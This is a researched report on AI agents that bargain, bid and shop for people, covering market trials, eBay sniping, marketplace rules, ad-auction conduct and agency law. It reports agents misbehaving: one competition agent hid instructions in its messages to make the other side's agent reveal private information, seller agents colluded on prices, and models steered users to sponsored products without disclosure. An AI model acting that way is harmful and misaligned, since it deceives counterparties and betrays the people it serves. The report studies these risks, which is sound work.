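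Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could directly check the first link, from the principal to the agent. The agents' rankings put 61% of pairs in the same order as their principals' rankings. Ten books form 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, while guessing would be expected to get 22 or 23 right.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for trading. Even when an agent successfully trades a book for one it ranks higher, its principal will prefer the new book only 61% of the time, if the two books are a typical pair. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly.

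Half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The others were also supposed to make sure that everybody went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic and *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, both report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a ruthless agent did 0.02 better than a cooperative one, while an agent based on Opus did 0.12 better than one based on Haiku.

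This is better evidence than Project Deal's that the model matters more than the negotiating style, because the researchers set the instructions instead of leaving them to the participants. But Clubic reports that the score came from Claude's ranking of the books. The score therefore measures how well each agent got what it believed its principal wanted. Since the agents were wrong about so many pairs, a gain of 0.12 may have made much less difference to the people who took the books home.

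The cooperative instruction also raises a question of loyalty. An agent that gives up a better book so that someone else isn't left without one serves the group at its principal's expense. The average loss was small in this market, and some people would happily accept it to help a colleague. They might feel differently if the agent were negotiating their salary or rent. People can agree to the instruction only if the operator tells them about it.

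### Language models tend to concede

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models bargain when nobody has asked for a particular style. They compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with the same rules. The statistical agents earned the most, though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned about the same overall. The models made cautious, conceding offers that other models usually accepted, while people proposed trades that followed norms of fairness and were rejected more often.

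The people and the models earned these similar amounts trading within their own groups, so the comparison doesn't show how a conceding model would do against a tough person or program. A habit of conceding costs little when both sides share it, but it could cost Ruth a lot if her agent concedes and Tom's does not.

Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed a much larger set of negotiations: more than 180,000 between agents in an MIT competition, over matters such as job contracts and leases. According to Realtid, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. In the book trade, ruthlessness brought a small gain. The results may differ because of the goods, the models or the way researchers scored the deals, but neither gives a principal much reason to demand a ruthless agent.

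### Leaked limits and misleading messages

Some agents in the MIT competition also cheated. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages, which led the other side's agent to reveal private information. This is a form of prompt injection, which could also distort a group's deliberation.

The most damaging thing an agent can give away is usually its principal's limit. Tom's agent has to know that he would pay up to $80 for the bicycle, or it can't tell which offers to refuse. If Ruth's agent learns this figure, it can ask for $79 and refuse to go lower, when Tom might otherwise have paid $55. Because $79 is within his limit, Tom has no obvious sign that anything went wrong. In a second-price auction, a rival who learned Tom's limit could not use it so directly.

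An operator could keep the limit in a separate program that only approves or blocks a finished deal. The agent could not reveal the limit because it would have no access to it, but it would also have to negotiate without knowing how far it could go. The other side could still estimate the limit by making a series of demands and watching which ones failed.

An agent can also lose money by believing what others tell it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this outside a market. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from the contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%,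 while Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%. If this carries over to bargaining, people with weaker agents would be at a disadvantage because their agents would be easier to deceive as well as worse at haggling.

In another of these experiments, three to eight sellers' agents competed on price. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A buyer in such a market could have an excellent agent and still pay too much, since every seller would quote the same price.

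Such failures are hard to measure in trials with real people, because researchers don't know exactly what each item is worth to each person. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation, avoids this problem by using synthetic customers and businesses. Their agents go through a whole purchase, from searching and asking questions to negotiating and paying. Researchers can compare the outcome with what ideal agents would have achieved, and test how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

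An agent may be biased by the order in which offers arrive. Suppose Ruth's agent asks three shops for a lamp and takes the first offer within her limit. It will then accept an offer of 30 euros even if an offer of 22 euros arrives a second later, so shops have more reason to answer quickly than to cut their prices. In a simulation, researchers can send the same offers in a different order and see whether the agent's choice changes. The language models that voted for whichever policy came first would have failed a similar test.

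### If better agents cost more

Operators already charge for their stronger agents. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to subscribers on certain paid plans, and Meta charges people who exceed its agent's free allowance. Vaccaro sees agents as an opportunity for people who could never afford a professional negotiator, but warns that existing inequalities in bargaining power could grow if the wealthy get the best agents first.

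The figures from Project Deal suggest that paying for a better agent may be worthwhile for each person but much less so for everyone as a group. If only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price falls by $2.45, ending 23 cents above where it started. Both now pay for a better model, and neither has gained much from the other. Together they benefit only if better agents also find trades that would not otherwise have happened. Opus users did complete about two more deals each, but Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals.

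Human representatives work under rules that limit such differences. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how hard an agent should press its client's case, when it should check with the client and how far it should distrust the other side's agent.

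A certificate could set a minimum standard, but it wouldn't make a cheap agent equal to an expensive one. The test of understanding checks whether an agent knows what its principal wants, since even the best negotiator does badly if it is wrong about that. A simple version could follow the book trade. The principal would rank ten items, and the operator would count how many pairs the agent puts in the same order. If the score is low, the agent could ask more questions before it starts to trade.

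## Observation: agents in online auctions, advertising and governance

In the market trials, researchers chose the agents and wrote the rules. Elsewhere, companies make those choices for commercial reasons, and outsiders can study only the records they can get. Some of the best early records come from eBay, which has bid for its users since the 1990s.

### eBay's automatic bidding

Suppose Ruth finds a lamp on eBay at a current price of $20 and enters a maximum of $40. eBay's proxy bidding, which the site now calls automatic bidding, then raises her bid in steps as rivals bid against her. *Automatic bidding*, a help page on eBay's Canadian site, lists steps from 5 cents for the cheapest items to $100 for those at $5,000 or more. At $30 the step is $1, so if Tom enters a maximum of $30, Ruth's bid goes to $31. If he tries again with $39.50, her bid goes to $40, her maximum.

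Ruth therefore pays about one step more than the second-highest maximum, much like in a second-price auction. The company that runs the auction also runs the agent and sees everyone's maximum. The agent can make very few mistakes, because Ruth gives it a single number and it follows a fixed rule.

In 1999 eBay advised bidders to enter the most they would pay, once and early, and let its system bid for them up to that amount. Many experienced bidders ignored this and bid in the last seconds, a practice called sniping. Some used a second agent to snipe for them, such as eSnipe, a service that stored a customer's bid and submitted it just before the auction closed.

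### How the closing rule produces late bids

Sniping makes sense because rivals can respond to an early bid. Suppose Tom would pay up to $35 but doesn't understand automatic bidding, so he enters $15 and raises his bid whenever someone passes him. If Ruth enters her maximum of $40 early, Tom raises his bid to $35 and she pays $36. If she enters it in the last seconds, he has no time to react and she pays $15.50. If Tom would have gone to $50, the late bid could still win her the lamp, even though he values it more.

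Bidding late also protects Ruth from a dishonest seller, who can use a second account to push the price up towards a maximum bid she entered early. In an antiques auction, bidding late keeps an expert's opinion of an item private until it is too late for other bidders to copy it.

Sniping can benefit bidders even when they all understand the rules. *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2006) models auctions in which some very late bids fail to arrive. Suppose Ruth and Tom both value a lamp at $10, bidding starts near zero, and each late bid has a 10% chance of getting lost. If both bid $10 early, the winner pays $10 and gains nothing. If both wait, Ruth has a 9% chance that her bid arrives and Tom's doesn't, which would get her the lamp for almost nothing. Her expected gain is about 90 cents, and so is Tom's. Neither wants to bid early, because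 the other would respond at once and the price would rise to $10. By waiting, they tacitly collude without any learning algorithm, and the seller's expected revenue falls from $10 to about $8.10.

Amazon also ran auctions at the time, with a similar bidding agent but a different closing rule. Any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without another bid. Tom always had time to respond to Ruth's bid, so she had little to gain by bidding late.

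Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), compared 240 auctions on each site, half for computers and half for antiques, from October 1999 to January 2000. The table counts the auctions in which the last bid arrived within a given time of the deadline. For Amazon, the deadline is the one that would have applied without that bid.

| Last bid arrived in the final | eBay | Amazon |
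|---|---|---|
| Hour | 163 | 54 |
| Ten minutes | 132 | 28 |
| Minute | 89 | 1 |
| Ten seconds | 29 | 0 |

The two sites also differed in other ways. eBay was much larger, and buyers and sellers chose where to trade, so its users might have been people who like bidding late. Roth and Ockenfels used the number of ratings a bidder had collected as a rough measure of experience, and found that more experienced bidders bid later on eBay but somewhat earlier on Amazon. A difference in users could explain why bids came later on eBay, but it would not easily explain why experience worked in opposite directions on the two sites. On eBay, late bids were also more common for antiques than for computers, as one would expect if experts were bidding late to hide what they knew.

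Laboratory work supports the same explanation. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) randomly assigned people to auctions with different closing rules and told each person what the item was worth to them. They found the same difference in late bidding.

Roth and Ockenfels also sent a questionnaire to 368 eBay users who had bid in the last minute, and a fifth replied. Of the respondents, 91% said they had planned to bid late, usually to avoid a bidding war. More than 90% never used sniping software. Most had at some point started a bid that arrived too late. eSnipe reported that 4.5% of its late bids failed in September 2000.

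eBay's agent did what each bidder told it to do, and the advice that came with it would have been sound in a sealed auction. The closing rule made that advice costly to follow. A principal who wants to know when to give an agent her true maximum therefore has to know what her rivals can see and whether they have time to respond.

### Which agents a marketplace lets in

A sniping service works for the bidder, while the marketplace runs its own automatic bidding. This distinction matters more now that language models let outside agents search, compare and buy.

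On 20 February 2026 a new clause in eBay's user agreement took effect for existing users. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compared the old and new wording. The old agreement already prohibited robots and "other automated means" of using the site without eBay's permission. The new one adds that this includes "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, so the clause mainly spells out an existing ban. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) had reported similar wording two months earlier in eBay's file of instructions for automated visitors.

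The exception for agents with permission matters because it lets eBay keep offering its own agent while deciding which rivals may compete with it. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* gives OpenAI's Operator as an example of an agent that eBay allows, and Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots* reports that eBay's chief executive did not rule out allowing more.

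The bar was still in place in November 2026. eBay revised its agreement again in June, but the changes summarised in Morton's *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026* (2026) concern live sales, shipping and arbitration. Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta* (2026) describes the clause as current and reports that eBay had also begun to stop Muse, Meta's personal agent, from reading listings. One user had relied on Muse for a daily summary of watches for sale. Enforcement looks uneven. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that Muse's access was inconsistent on 12 November and that an eBay spokesperson called the company's approach to outside agents selective.

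In October 2026, Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", due the following month, which let AI agents shop for customers but limit what they can spend. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer registers each agent separately and either approves every purchase or sets a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. CNA's article of the same title adds that agents can't see payment card data and that customers can withdraw access at any time.

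A spending limit helps prevent large mistakes, but it doesn't make an agent act in its user's interest. With a limit of $50, Ruth's agent can still buy a lamp for $49 when the same lamp costs $30 elsewhere. Having Ruth approve each purchase helps only if she knows about the cheaper lamp.

Amazon is more restrictive than either company. It blocks outside shopping agents, including Muse, and promotes its own. It also sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the order never took effect, and in August the federal appeals court for the western states overturned it. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the court reasoned that the law against unauthorised computer access concerns access by a person, and that Comet's agent was "a tool, not a person", so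 the customer was the one who accessed Amazon. The court also gave weight to the fact that Comet ran on the customer's own device, so the ruling might not protect an agent that connects from its operator's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

This doesn't give people a right to bring their own agent. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* quotes Amazon as saying it remained confident in its case. A marketplace can also still block agents technically or sue over a breach of its terms, such as eBay's clause.

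Marketplaces have some reason for caution. Infobae describes how a user could have the agent Muse hold goods on The RealReal, a resale site for designer items, by repeatedly adding them to the cart. The agent served its user well but kept the goods from every other buyer. The site later updated its bot protection.

People still delegate very little buying to software agents. Infobae reports that Uber completed four rides ordered through outside assistants in the third quarter of 2026. DoorDash, a delivery company, counted several hundred such orders out of 993 million. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by October, so downloads are a poor guide to how much buying people delegate.

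### When the auction's operator also bids

Online advertisers normally delegate their bidding to software. The company that runs the auction often supplies this autobidder too, as Google does. A small advertiser with a Google Ads account tells Google what it wants, and Google Ads bids on its behalf. Many of those bids go to AdX, an exchange that Google also owns. Many publishers also use Google's software to manage the advertising space they sell.

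Project Bernanke, a Google program that began in 2013, shows what such a position makes possible. This account comes mainly from the complaint that Texas and other states brought against Google, so its claims about motive and harm are allegations. AdX ran second-price auctions at the time, and Google Ads sent it the two highest bids from its own advertisers. The states say Google Ads lowered or removed the second bid, which reduced what the publisher received, but still charged the winning advertiser as if that bid had stood. The difference went into a pool, which Google Ads used to raise its advertisers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost.

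Suppose Ruth bids 10 euros for an advertising slot through Google Ads, and Tom bids 8. The example leaves out Google's ordinary fee.

| | Bids sent for Ruth and Tom | Outside bid | Winner | Ruth pays | Publisher receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot, bids unchanged | 10 and 8 | 3 | Ruth | 8 | 8 |
| First slot, second bid lowered | 10 and 4 | 3 | Ruth | 8 | 4 |
| Second slot, bids unchanged | 10 and 8 | 11 | Outside bidder | 0 | 10 |
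| Second slot, top bid raised | 12 and 8 | 11 | Ruth | 10 | 11 |

Google Ads puts 4 euros from the first slot in the pool and takes 1 euro out for the second. Ruth has no obvious cause for complaint, because she wins an extra slot and never pays more than she bid, but she would have paid 4 euros for the first slot instead of 8 if Google Ads had passed its saving on. The first publisher loses 4 euros, the second gains 1, and a bidder that uses another company's software loses a slot it should have won.

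Google acknowledged the program in a 2021 court filing but denied that it was improper. It argued that the bidding data it used were comparable to what other buying tools hold, and has said that the states misrepresent its business. Lowering the second bid stopped saving money when the exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019, because a losing bid no longer sets the price.

The US Justice Department and a group of states brought a separate case in Virginia. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the software that publishers use to sell advertising space and for the exchanges where the auctions take place, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. She rejected the claim that Google had also monopolised the market for the networks through which advertisers buy space. These findings under competition law do not establish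 that Google Ads cheated the advertisers it bid for. Google said that it had won half of the case and would appeal the other half.

At a hearing on remedies in September 2025, the Justice Department asked that Google sell AdX, its ad exchange, while Google offered to make its products work better with those of rivals. In the same month, the European Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros. The Commission's decision dealt more directly with how the agents behaved, finding that Google Ads favoured AdX by mostly avoiding rival exchanges and placing its bids there. Google called the decision wrong and said it would appeal.

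An advertiser could hardly have detected any of this from her own account, which shows what she spent and which slots she won. The evidence was in internal documents that Google had to produce in court.

### Rivals who share a bidding agency

Large advertisers often hire a specialist agency to bid for them, and the same agency may work for their competitors. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines bid 10, 7 and 4 euros in a second-price auction, and one agency bids for both Ruth and Tom. If it withholds Tom's bid, which would have lost anyway, Ruth still wins but pays 4 euros instead of 7. This is simpler than the collusion in the simulations, because nobody has to learn anything or trust a rival. As in the Bernanke allegations, an agent suppresses a second bid, but here the saving goes to the client.

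Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti measured the effect in *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021). They combined records of which agencies large American advertisers used with data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They then used an algorithm to sort the keywords into groups that could serve as separate markets, and worked out how far a few agencies controlled the bidding in each.

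Decarolis and Rovigatti used mergers between agencies to estimate how concentrated bidding affects Google's revenue. Simply comparing markets would have been misleading, because agencies may attract more clients where prices are already rising, which could hide a fall in revenue or create a false one. When two agency groups merge, bidding becomes more concentrated where their clients compete and stays the same elsewhere. The companies are unlikely to have merged because of the price of one group of keywords, so differences between markets after a merger are better evidence of the effect of concentration. They estimated that the average rise in concentration due to mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11%.

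That figure includes more than withheld bids, because a merged agency also has more data and may have better software, so it can avoid wasteful bids without any coordination. In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2023), Decarolis and three co-authors looked specifically for coordination, using confidential data from a major search engine. They detected it in 55% of the cases of shared bidding they observed, and estimated the search engine's maximum loss at between 5.3% and 10.4% of revenue.

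Ruth and Tom each benefit from this arrangement when their own bid is the higher one, but Tom depends on the agency to decide fairly whose bid to hold back when the two are close. An agency with one large and one small client has an obvious temptation to favor the large one. Neither study measured how agencies divided the savings among their clients.

The search engine can respond by changing the auction. In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (2020), Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta showed in theory that when advertisers share an agency, the strategy-proof VCG auction raises more revenue and allocates slots better than the generalized second-price auction then common on search engines. Economists generally regard VCG as vulnerable to collusion.

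### AI delegates in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by online vote and carries out many of them automatically through programs on a blockchain. A member's voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens they own. Turnout is often low, and many DAOs let members assign their votes to a more active person, called a delegate.

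The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, wants software agents to vote on members' behalf. In 2025 Lane Rettig, who worked on AI and governance there, said the agents would learn members' views from interviews, past votes and messages. He expected to start with agents that only give advice, then introduce agents that represent groups, and finally offer each member an agent. People would still have to approve the most important decisions, such as those about large sums of money.

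This was only a plan, so it shows that a foundation took the idea seriously, not that members' agents voted well. *DAO-AI* (2025) comes closer to practice. It describes an AI voter whose choices on more than 3,000 real proposals from established DAOs agreed strongly with the results. But the proposals had already been decided, so the agent's votes affected nobody. An agent that supports whatever usually passes would also do well on this test, even though it would vote against the wishes of members in the minority.

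DAOs could eventually provide better evidence than most deployed systems, because many publish every ballot. Researchers would still need to know which ballots came from software, and to ask members how they would have voted themselves.

### Values that nobody records

Even a public record of bids leaves out much of what researchers need. Roth and Ockenfels note that the price on eBay sometimes doubled in the last minute. A bidder who entered an amount during that minute could find that the price had already passed it. eBay refused such bids, so the people who made them do not appear in the data, even though they tried to buy the item.

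The bids that do appear are hard to interpret. If Tom stops at $15, the lamp may be worth $15 to him, or he may have planned to come back and missed the deadline. About 90% of the late bidders in the survey said that something had at times kept them from bidding as planned. In an advertising auction, the same low bid may come from an advertiser with a low value, an agent that is saving its budget, an agency that protects another client, or an operator that altered the bid on its way to the exchange.

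Operators can rule out some of these explanations because they have the instructions that principals gave and the bids that their agents submitted, but they rarely share both. The first study by Decarolis and Rovigatti had to rely on outside estimates of keyword prices and traffic, and the later one depended on a search engine's cooperation. Even operators know only what advertisers tell them. An advertiser who enters a target of 10 euros per sale may have chosen it carelessly or misstated it on purpose.

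Sales figures have the same weakness. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) quote Walmart's chief executive as saying that shoppers who use the company's assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more than those who don't. Owens and Law take this as a sign that Sparky works for Walmart. It may, but people with long shopping lists may also be more likely to ask for help. Walmart could test whether Sparky raises spending by offering it to a random half of its customers, but the results wouldn't show whether customers were glad of what they spent.

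### What a human agent would owe

The law has long dealt with agents whose principals can't watch them. In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under her control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, states that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The agent may not use her confidential information for its own purposes, or act for the other side of the deal without her consent. It must also tell her facts that it knows would matter to her.

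If Ruth hired a human bidder who secretly told the auctioneer her limit, she could sue him without proving that he had bid badly. The duty therefore helps with the problem of hidden data, because it makes the agent responsible for disclosing a conflict that the principal could never discover. An estate agent, for example, can represent both buyer and seller only if both consent once they know the facts, though Owens and Law, who give the example, say that the agent can't represent both. A shared advertising agency could ask its clients for the same kind of consent.

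Software does not owe these duties. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, much as the appeals court did with Comet's agent in 2026. That ruling concerned access to computers and did not address loyalty, but its reasoning also suggests that software owes no duties, since a tool can't have obligations. Contract law has nonetheless allowed software to make binding deals for decades. The US model law on electronic transactions, which nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviews it. So Ruth can be bound by what her agent buys even though the agent owes her no duties.

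In June 2026 Owens and Law were still calling for the duties of human agents to cover AI agents, which they said operated under no such constraints. Both work for an advocacy group and are arguing for new rules, so their article is not a legal authority. It cites a University of Washington and Princeton study in which language models with an incentive to favour a company usually steered users towards more expensive sponsored products, and often did not disclose that someone had paid for the recommendation.

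Owens and Law acknowledge that consumer protection law already covers unfair practices and undisclosed endorsements. But those rules mostly forbid deception, while a duty of loyalty would require the agent to look for the cheaper lamp. Such a duty would also need a clear standard, because an agent that buys from a shop with faster delivery may be disloyal or may be acting on Ruth's need for the lamp tomorrow.

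The software's operator is a more promising target for legal duties than the software itself, because it is a company and can owe duties like any other. Shahidi and colleagues point out that economists usually deal with a disloyal agent by designing a contract that makes disloyalty unprofitable. A program has no income to lose, so such a contract has to bind the operator. If a company offers to shop or bid for Ruth, whether it has agreed to be her legal agent would depend on what it promised and how much control she kept. The company will probably state in its terms of service that it has not agreed to this.
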